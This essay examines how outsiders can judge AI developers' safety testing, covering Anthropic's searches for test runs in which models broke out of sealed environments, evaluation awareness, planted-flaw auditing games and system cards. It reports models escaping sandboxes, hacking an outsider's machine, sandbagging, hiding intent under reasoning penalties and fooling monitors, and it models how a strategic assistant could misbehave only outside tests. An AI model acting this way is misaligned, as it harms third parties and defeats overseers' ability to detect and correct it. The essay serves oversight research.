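Anthropic's search for break-ins in its old test runs is a rare example of how coverage and sensitivity affect a result. The July search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, so six runs were involved in total, or about one in every 23,500. PBS reported that the review looked specifically for evidence that models could reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It covered only cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed models could do so.

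Before the fourth incident became public, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to complain that its answers were incomplete. The office asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

The July search missed the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. This looks like a failure of coverage, which reading the searched transcripts more closely would not have fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried repeatedly to give up, but could not because of a fault in the test software. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. It got out by the same route as a model in one of the July incidents, so checking every test with that route might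 have uncovered the break-in sooner. Anthropic found the set of runs only while gathering records for METR, which suggests that an outside request for records can improve coverage even before the outsider reads them.

The September search covered 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the July one. It included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, logs from AI agents that other agents had started, and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage kept only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Since the search found nothing new as serious as the four known incidents, it is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other break-ins of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about misalignment that doesn't involve the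 internet, because the first stage might have discarded a transcript of a model sabotaging code inside a sealed environment. The total of four also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. That looks thousands of times better than the July figure, even though Anthropic now knew of one more incident. Many of the added transcripts probably came from tests with no internet connection, where a break-in of this kind was impossible. A buyer estimating how often models break in when they can should divide the number of incidents by only the number of runs where a break-in was possible.

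The September search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence of its sensitivity. But a search that had only a 47 percent chance of catching each incident would still find all four 1 time in 20. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. Planting defects and counting how many a search finds would be a better test of sensitivity.

Anthropic tried something related by running its newer monitoring systems on the incidents. The systems that can block a model's actions as it works reliably caught the behaviour. Those that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A buyer might therefore ask whether Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts relied on the models' actions or on what they wrote about them.

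### How Anthropic argues from what it has not found

Anthropic's August 2026 report assesses the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will cause a catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. It counts a form of misalignment as known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and as unknown otherwise. It divides severe unknown misalignment into pervasive misalignment, which training or testing should reveal because it shows up across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

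The report treats the total risk as the sum of the risks from known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that its expected catastrophic harm is low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic argues that the probability is very low. Earlier Claude models showed no such misalignment, and alignment tests of the newer models found none. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to see. Anthropic makes a similar argument about unknown context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence.

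Most of this is reasoning from null results, so it depends on how likely misalignment would have been to show up if it were present. It relies most on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a Substack commentary, that by the report's own account many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

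Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of models are misaligned, that tests catch 80 percent of those if the first claim is true and none if it is false, and that the claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, whether or not the model is misaligned. A null result then leaves a 3 percent chance that the model is misaligned. More than a third of that risk comes from the 10 percent chance that the claim is false, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce that part.

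Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it was being evaluated and hide those capabilities. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in tools that translate a model's internal activity into words without relying on the model's own account.

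Mowshowitz also asks whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, given that it overlooked three break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This problem differs from covert capability, because Anthropic found that the models had never tried to conceal what they did, and the evidence was in files that nobody had checked. A null result could therefore be weak evidence even if the claim about covert capabilities is entirely correct.

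Another argument in the report is that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If each of ten attempts has an independent 30 percent chance of discovery, the chance of catching at least one is 97 percent. But if the monitors are blind to that kind of attempt, they will probably miss all ten.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report.

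A different part of the report discloses that Anthropic's bioweapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. These filters, called classifiers, run automatically alongside a model to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with them in May 2025 but did not apply them to contractors' chats until April 2026. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, reports that about 50,000 contractors used the platforms, where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. According to the article, nobody noticed the gap because a setting meant only for the company's own staff had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the chats never reached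 any monitoring system.

The gap concerned misuse by people, but a search for misalignment could fail in the same way. Someone could have read every monitoring log, found no alerts from these chats, and not learned that the chats were missing. A claim to have reviewed 100 percent of the logs therefore shows little until someone compares the logs with a separate count of what the models did. Anthropic's February risk report came out while the gap was still open, and did not address the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

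After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the affected conversations. The scan flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use. If those 62 were a random sample of the 1,197 and all were harmless, then by the rule of three, up to about 5 percent of the rest could be malicious, or more than 50 conversations. If reviewers picked the 62 most suspicious, the result is more reassuring, so a buyer would need to know how they chose. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery made other problems it didn't know about more likely.

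### When a model can tell that it is being tested

More tests help only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can lead it to behave differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of simple theoretical models to show how this affects testing. In its example, a company has built a coding assistant that has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it sees no deliberately insecure code, and expects users to give it 10,000 tasks.

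If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1 percent of the time, both in tests and after release, the odds that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000. The rule of three also assumes a fixed failure rate. But suppose a misaligned assistant acts strategically, cares only about what happens after release, and always knows when it is in a test. It will write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, so the company learns nothing from the tests about whether an assistant is misaligned.

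The company does better if it can make tests indistinguishable from real use. The assistant must then misbehave at the same rate in both. A high rate would get it caught, but a low rate would achieve little after release. If the assistant considers being released and behaving well no better than not being released, it does best by misbehaving in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it inserts an average of 10 security flaws after release.

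Under the same formula, if the company runs 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant misbehaves a tenth as often, and its chance of passing remains about 37 percent. The detection probability never rises much above 63 percent, however many tests the company runs. The extra tests are still useful, because an assistant that passes 10,000 tests inserts only about one flaw.

Even this benefit can disappear if the assistant can recognize some real tasks. Suppose 1 in 100 real tasks contains a giveaway, meaning something that could not appear in a test. With the same preferences as before, the assistant's best strategy is to insert flaws only when it sees a giveaway. It passes every test, then inserts flaws in about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks. Running more tests makes no difference, because the assistant never misbehaves in them. With 1,000 tests, this strategy becomes the best one when more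 than about 1 in 1,000 real tasks has a giveaway.

If giveaways are common in tests and rare in real use, the assistant instead treats a task without one as a good opportunity to misbehave, and more tests can catch it. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm the evaluator doesn't recognise. Such an assistant never has a reason to behave well, and no number of tests will reveal that harm.

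Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems. An assistant that plans around its own release is a worst case, and the 2026 break-ins do not fit it, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. But a model can act differently in tests without being strategic, so a developer that wants credit for the number of tests it runs has to show that the difference is small.

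Measuring the difference is hard. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, so evaluation awareness could make a model look worse than it is in this case. Anthropic says it is unsure how concerning the 30 percent is.

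Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure either. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its bounds in about 45 percent of replays, as before. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 percent of the time when asked normally, and 27 percent when told that its answer was a private note. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

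These replays suggest that it would be more useful to ask a developer how much the model's actions change when the same test looks more or less real. If they barely change, the number of tests is more informative. If they change a lot, the developer can try to make its tests more realistic. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the developer can also limit a released model's inputs to ones that match the tests. A buyer can do this too, by giving the model only the kinds of tasks the developer tested it on.

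## Testing the testing process with planted flaws

A developer can estimate its detection probability from its coverage, elicitation and review, but this takes a lot of guesswork because nobody knows what the search missed. A more direct method is to run the search on models deliberately made misaligned, each with a planted flaw. The share of planted flaws that the search finds measures how good the search is.

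In a typical trial, an outsider such as a certifier trains hidden defects into some copies of a model and leaves the rest clean. The outsider checks that each flawed copy misbehaves, then gives the developer all the copies without saying which are flawed. The developer runs its usual tests and names the copies it thinks are flawed. The outsider counts how many flawed copies the developer caught and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged.

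Without clean copies in the test, a developer could get a perfect score by flagging every model as flawed. Suppose it catches 15 of 20 flawed copies but also flags 5 of 20 clean ones. If 10 percent of the models it normally tests are misaligned, it will raise about 30 alarms for every 100 models, and only 7 or 8 of them will be real. Staff who see three false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously.

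### What a score of 15 out of 20 means

Finding 15 of 20 planted flaws gives a sensitivity of 75 percent. Because the flaws are planted in whole models, this figure covers the entire search, not just the reviewers, so it estimates the detection probability.

Twenty flaws is a small sample, though. With 15 found, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such flaws the process finds on average runs from 51 to 91 percent. A process that finds 51 percent on average would find 15 or more out of 20 about 1 time in 40, and one that finds 91 percent would find 15 or fewer about as often. If the outsider planted 100 flaws and the developer found 75, the interval would narrow to between 65 and 83 percent, but the trial would need five times as many flawed models.

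This uncertainty also affects how to interpret a null result. If 10 percent of models are misaligned to begin with, a null result from a search that catches 75 percent of them leaves a 2.7 percent chance that the model is misaligned. The chance is 5.2 percent at the low end of the interval for 20 flaws and 1 percent at the high end.

When a search also finds natural flaws, meaning ones that nobody planted, the score gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Software engineers call this method error seeding. Suppose the same process finds six natural flaws. At a catch rate of 75 percent, there are probably about eight in all, with two still hidden. The whole interval gives a total of about 7 to 12. Luck adds further doubt, since even a process with a true catch rate of exactly 75 percent would find six or fewer out of 12 flaws about 1 time in 18.

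These calculations assume that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. If the process catches natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, the six it found suggest a total of about 16, with ten still hidden.

### Planting records

An outsider can also plant transcripts in a developer's records, which is cheaper than training flawed models. For example, someone could have added 100 transcripts of invented break-ins to the 481 million that Anthropic searched in September. Counting how many passed the first filter, and how many of those Claude then recognised, would have given a separate score for each stage.

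Planted requests could also have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters. If someone had sent a fake dangerous request through the contractors' platforms every week, the lack of an alert would have shown that nothing was monitoring those chats.

But planted transcripts test only whether a developer would notice misbehaviour already in its files. The outsider has to plant whole models to learn whether the developer's tests would provoke a misaligned model into misbehaving.

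### Trials on AI models

AI researchers call these trials auditing games. In one of the first, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. The result was encouraging, but it involved only one flawed model, so it is weak evidence that auditors would find other flaws.

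Human games are also hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, points out that auditors cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts to recruit new ones each time. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which can start each game without knowing the answer. On the model from the human game, a single AI auditor found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42 percent. These figures may overstate the auditors' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing them.

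A different AI auditor, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review its many transcripts. With only ten behaviours, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 35 to 93 percent. A commenter on Anthropic's post complained that the auditors had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately doing poor research and faking solutions to programming tests. A buyer should therefore ask which flaws a developer missed as well as how many.

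A buyer would most like to see a trial of the testing process that a developer actually uses before release. Anthropic ran such a trial, which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. An automated auditor, with the same settings as in a real audit, produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each of the others.

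The automated auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but these findings got lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer that skipped this manual step to save time might publish a report that looked much the same, despite having had far less chance of catching anything.

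Treutlein and colleagues present the trial as a basic check, because they did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Catching all three saboteurs is also weak evidence that the process has a high chance of catching one, since a process with a 37 percent chance of catching each would catch all three 1 time in 20.

Auditors did much worse in a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can spot sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, and another had 160 person-hours to work out which were sandbagging. Each sandbagging model had to do at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password, to prove that the flaw was real. The clean models could have harmless oddities, such as switching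 languages, to tempt the auditors into false accusations. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to every sandbagging model and no more than 50 percent to every clean one, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough.

The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

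Anthropic's auditor got five out of five and the Institute's team got one, but these scores don't show that Anthropic's auditor was better. Anthropic's saboteurs didn't try to hide, while the Institute's auditors faced a team that was trying to beat them. A buyer can learn little from a developer's score without knowing how hard the planted flaws were to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of several toolsets, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent of the time with the best tool.

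The method of planting the behaviour made a similar difference. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so whoever plants the flaws could more than double a developer's score by choosing the easier method.

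The study also found that giving the auditor a good tool did not ensure that it used the tool well. The auditor never used one tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When another tool supplied transcripts from a separate automated tester, the auditor did slightly worse overall, succeeding 31 percent of the time. It found models that give in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied too much on the transcripts and explored less for itself. A developer's list of tools is therefore poor evidence of how well the developer searches for flaws.

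A developer today could probably do better than these percentages, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than current models. The study also can't show a buyer how often the auditor would flag a model that had no planted behaviour, because every model had one and wrong guesses weren't penalized.

None of these trials fully meets a buyer's needs. The only one that tested a developer's real process used flaws the developer had planted, and the auditor co-wrote the paper. A certificate could require an outsider to plant the flaws.

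### When the testers know about the trial

The human auditors in these games knew that they were in a trial. Medical laboratories have measured how much difference this can make.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, disguised test samples as blood from ordinary patients and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories. The laboratories also received the same samples openly, as part of a scheme that checks their accuracy. A result counted as wrong if it was off by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent, whichever was greater. The laboratories got 4.5 percent of the open samples wrong and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed on the open samples but would have failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues add that most of the differences were too small to matter clinically,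 but anyone relying on the open results would have thought errors were about a quarter as common as they were.

Laboratories can do better on open samples without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, even though it would analyse a real sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on the test. An AI developer could similarly put its best people on a trial, or let them read three times as many transcripts as usual.

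Disguising a flawed model is harder than disguising a blood sample because a developer knows which models it has trained, so it would probably require help from inside the company. A developer could copy the Houston Forensic Science Center's approach. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre's own quality staff study how each section normally receives its work, then make fake evidence and submit it as if it came from real cases. At an AI company, a separate team could enter a flawed model in the queue for testing before release, while an outsider chooses the flaw and records the results.

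Customers can also help plant flaws. For *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) had hospital administrators and methadone centres forward fake urine samples to the laboratories they normally used. A company that buys access to an AI model could, with the developer's agreement, stage an incident in its own account to see whether the developer's monitoring detects it.

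If a blind trial is impractical, the outsider can at least fix the staff, hours and settings in advance to match those of an ordinary audit. Anthropic did part of this when it ran its automated auditor with the usual settings.

Airports use a compromise in which staff know that trials happen but not when. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats, such as bombs, into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes how airports use the results to measure each screener's detection rate. Because the trials run continuously, they can show changes that a yearly test would miss. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports a study of such data from working screeners. When the workload was high, the detection rate dropped by 2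 percent after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. People who read AI transcripts all day may tire in the same way, and a developer that reports only the number of transcripts read would not notice.

Inserting fictional threats may also help screeners find real ones. Real bombs are so rare that screeners get used to clearing every bag, and regularly seeing fictional ones counteracts this. Serious misalignment is rare in transcripts too, so reviewers might stay more alert if some examples were planted. In that case, the measured detection rate would apply only while the planting continued.

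### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The main objection to these trials is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, which would make a developer's score too high. Airports have run into this problem. In a simulated screening task, security officers were more likely to spot an inserted threat when it fitted poorly with the other items in the bag.

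There are reasons to expect the same with AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings. A flaw that developed gradually might be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues likewise suspect that some of the incriminating statements their saboteur models made were a side effect of the training, although their auditor also found open sabotage by all three models.

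Another problem is that people can plant only flaws they have thought of. Someone planting flaws before the Mythos 5 break-in might have overlooked that kind of exercise, as Anthropic did. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, which lists eight routes to catastrophe and argues against each. Dealing with eight known dangers is good evidence about unknown ones only if the developer did not prepare specifically for those eight.

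Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the objection. Its audit caught every saboteur in the trial, but its audits before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the Mythos 5 break-in. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same biased reasoning and recklessness. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing after earlier calling the practice unethical. A trial that counts each flaw only as found or missed would have scored this as a success. An outsider could instead plant mild and severe versions of the same flaw and ask the developer to say how bad each one is.

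Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, which they note may hide it better than if it had emerged by accident in training. Their models also didn't need to reason about sandbagging in writing, whereas a model that did might reveal it. In Anthropic's trial, even the clean models misbehaved more than the versions Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Subtracting a fixed amount from a developer's score therefore can't correct it.

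A low score is still informative if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, because a process that misses planted flaws will probably miss natural ones too. Even a high score rules out some kinds of carelessness, such as never reading the transcripts that an automated auditor flags. Outsiders can also plant flaws in several ways and report each score separately, so that a buyer who sees 51 percent for one method and 22 percent for another can use the lower figure.

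The trials can also include natural flaws. Once a developer has discovered a flaw in an old model, an outsider can give that model to auditors who don't know about the flaw, along with the models that have planted flaws. If the auditors find the natural flaws about as often as the planted ones, the buyer has more reason to trust the score. Few such flaws are known so far, and auditors may recognise the famous ones.

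A buyer who only wants to compare two developers can use unrealistically easy flaws, because the more diligent developer should still find more of them if both search the same set of models. But small trials can't separate developers whose detection rates are fairly close. Even if each has a 65 percent chance of finding any given flaw, their scores out of 20 will differ by four or more about a quarter of the time. The set also has to stay secret and change regularly, because developers could otherwise practise on it. Sheshadri and colleagues published all their models to help researchers improve their tools, so that collection is unsuitable for ranking developers.

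## Reading what the developer publishes about its tests

Few buyers can arrange a trial with planted flaws, so most have to judge a developer's diligence from what it publishes. The main document is the system card, which a developer releases with a model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. A careless developer can publish one too, so buyers need to know which parts would be hard for it to imitate.

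### What makes a sign of effort believable

Michael Spence published the standard theory of this problem in 1973, using hiring as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If a degree is worth the effort only for able people, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. Economists call an action like earning the degree a signal. Employers would learn nothing from a degree that everyone found equally easy to earn.

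In the worked example, buyers pay 89.1 for a model they believe the developer tested well and 50 for an untested one. If buyers believe it, a careful developer earns 22 more per model than it would by selling untested models, while a careless one that fools them earns 39.1 more. Buyers can use a signal to tell the two apart if it costs the careful developer less than 22 per model and the careless one more than 39.1. If either can produce an impressive 200-page report for 5 per model, both will, and buyers will learn nothing from it. If some other evidence costs the careful developer 5 and the careless one 45, only the careful one will supply it.

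The extra cost to a careless developer usually comes from having to do the testing after all, or from the risk of getting caught faking it. If a fake has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, faking stops being worthwhile once exposure would cost the developer about 196 per model.

Length is a weak signal by this standard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes the length but complains that the report often focuses on the wrong details and gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. The report's general sections on elicitation and outside testing are about a page each, although it also discusses both under particular risks. Detail does help in one way, because a former employee or an outside tester could contradict each specific claim.

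Naming a test also takes little effort, since a developer can run an easy version of it. When OpenAI measured how reliably its o1 model avoided giving unsafe answers to harmful requests, o1 scored 100 percent on the standard test, but the older GPT-4o had already scored 99. On a harder set, o1 scored 92 percent and GPT-4o scored 71. A developer that published only the standard test would report a nearly perfect score but give almost no evidence of improvement. A buyer can ask whether any model has ever failed the test.

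A test plan that a developer publishes in advance is more useful to readers if it is specific. A careless developer can promise "rigorous evaluation" and do little, but if it promises 3,000 runs in 300 situations before release, it must either do them or visibly break its word. Vague promises are easier to break. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card. Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders could not check this without the card.

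Transcripts of tests are stronger evidence because a careless developer would have to run the tests to produce them, while a careful one already has them and mainly has to remove private information. But the developer can still choose flattering examples, so a buyer learns more from 50 transcripts drawn at random from a numbered list than from 500 that the developer picked.

Giving outsiders early access may be even stronger evidence of testing effort, because a careless developer runs a greater risk than a careful one that outsiders will find something it missed. The strength of this evidence depends on the terms of access and on whether the developer was free to refuse.

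### Mistakes that developers report themselves

When a developer publishes a mistake that nobody else knew about, buyers learn that it searched in at least one place, because a developer that never looked for problems would have found none to report.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that in one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Finding unmentioned shortcuts takes more work than searching the model's reasoning for admissions, and a developer that did only the easier search could have truthfully reported the 61 percent fall as an improvement.

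The admission probably did Google little harm, though, because the company used it to support its policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) had also already shown the same effect: penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent. A buyer would want to know how long the penalty was active before anyone noticed, and whether any model on sale came from that run.

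Anthropic has reported a mistake that cost it more to fix. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that by spring Anthropic was building training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Its reviewers had also dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. Stopping work for a month is expensive. The detail about the reviewers helps a buyer estimate how much Anthropic's earlier reviews had missed, though Anthropic told the public only months later.

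Anthropic's August risk report disclosed several more mistakes, including that nobody was monitoring a group of AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His opinion of the company improved somewhat, assuming that it had not left out the worst.

Counting admissions is a poor way to compare developers. A careful developer that finds 80 percent of its 5 serious problems will have 4 to report, and so will a careless developer that finds 20 percent of its 20. Readers learn more from how a developer found each problem and whether it would have become public anyway. Anthropic found its fourth break-in in its own files, which is better evidence of diligence than OpenAI's confirmation of the German wiki episode after outsiders had made it public.

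### Was the tested model the one on sale?

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and readers of its system card soon noticed that it had done worse on some tests than its preview version. An OpenAI engineer who posts as Roon explained that the company had run those tests on an earlier version, which followed instructions less well. Roon added that fast progress meant the company had to write more system cards. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that a document meant to show whether o1 was dangerous had described a weaker model under the same name.

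In the PDF of the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI warned only that its tests covered the whole family of o1 models and that results for the model in use might vary slightly. In the web version, OpenAI (2024) specifies that it ran its tests of harmful answers on the released model. It used a "near-final" version for its tests of dangerous capabilities and for red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. By this account, Mowshowitz was wrong to conclude that the tests of harmful answers had also used an earlier version, a mistake that a clearer PDF would have prevented.

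OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied because later training had brought only small improvements, such as better instruction following. Such improvements can greatly affect a capability test. METR, one of the outside testers, judged that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. A model that followed instructions better might have succeeded at some of those tasks. The effect on misalignment is harder to predict, since such a model might respect limits more reliably or pursue a badly chosen goal more persistently.

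One of the card's most relevant figures on misalignment came from a third version of the model. OpenAI used another model to look for deception in 102,443 pieces of written reasoning, and that monitoring model flagged 0.17 percent of them. OpenAI calls these o1's responses but also writes that o1-preview produced them. The monitoring model had been 92 percent accurate on a small set of examples. Its errors there were probably mostly failures to flag deception, because if it had wrongly flagged 8 percent of honest answers, it would have flagged far more than 0.17 percent of the large sample. If half of the examples were deceptive, it missed about one in six of those.

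Developers can easily prevent this confusion. In its later *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI states which results came from a near-final version and that all the others came from the version it launched. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI discloses that it ran every test on a near-final version, so a buyer has to ask what changed after the tests. xAI also adds a fixed safety reminder and input filters when it sells access to the model, and the buyer needs to know whether the tests included them.

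A developer can test the wrong version of a model by accident, though a dishonest one could also do it on purpose. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A system card cannot rule out this kind of cheating, because the developer writes the card.

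### How long did the testers have?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. When Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

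OpenAI did not immediately publish more in response to the criticism. That same month it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Fortune points out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. For GPT-5, OpenAI did disclose that METR had access to the model for three weeks before release.

These periods are hard to compare. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that GPT-4's six months included internal use as well as safety testing, and that OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5 may have lasted longer than METR's three weeks. A long gap before release is also weak evidence of careful testing, because a careless developer may wait for business reasons. Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, but a buyer cannot tell from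 that how much of the time was spent on testing.

A short testing period is not always a bad sign, because automation can speed up testing. The automated auditor in Anthropic's trial with saboteurs produced about 2,100 transcripts, far more than a small team could have written by hand in the same time. Human review is harder to speed up. If staff need 10 minutes to read a transcript, reading 3,000 takes 500 hours, or a full week for about 12 people. If a developer says three people read them all in a week, either they skimmed or the developer is counting transcripts that only an AI read. A buyer should therefore ask how many days the testers had with the final version, how many people worked on it and what they read themselves.

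### What did the developer try and leave out?

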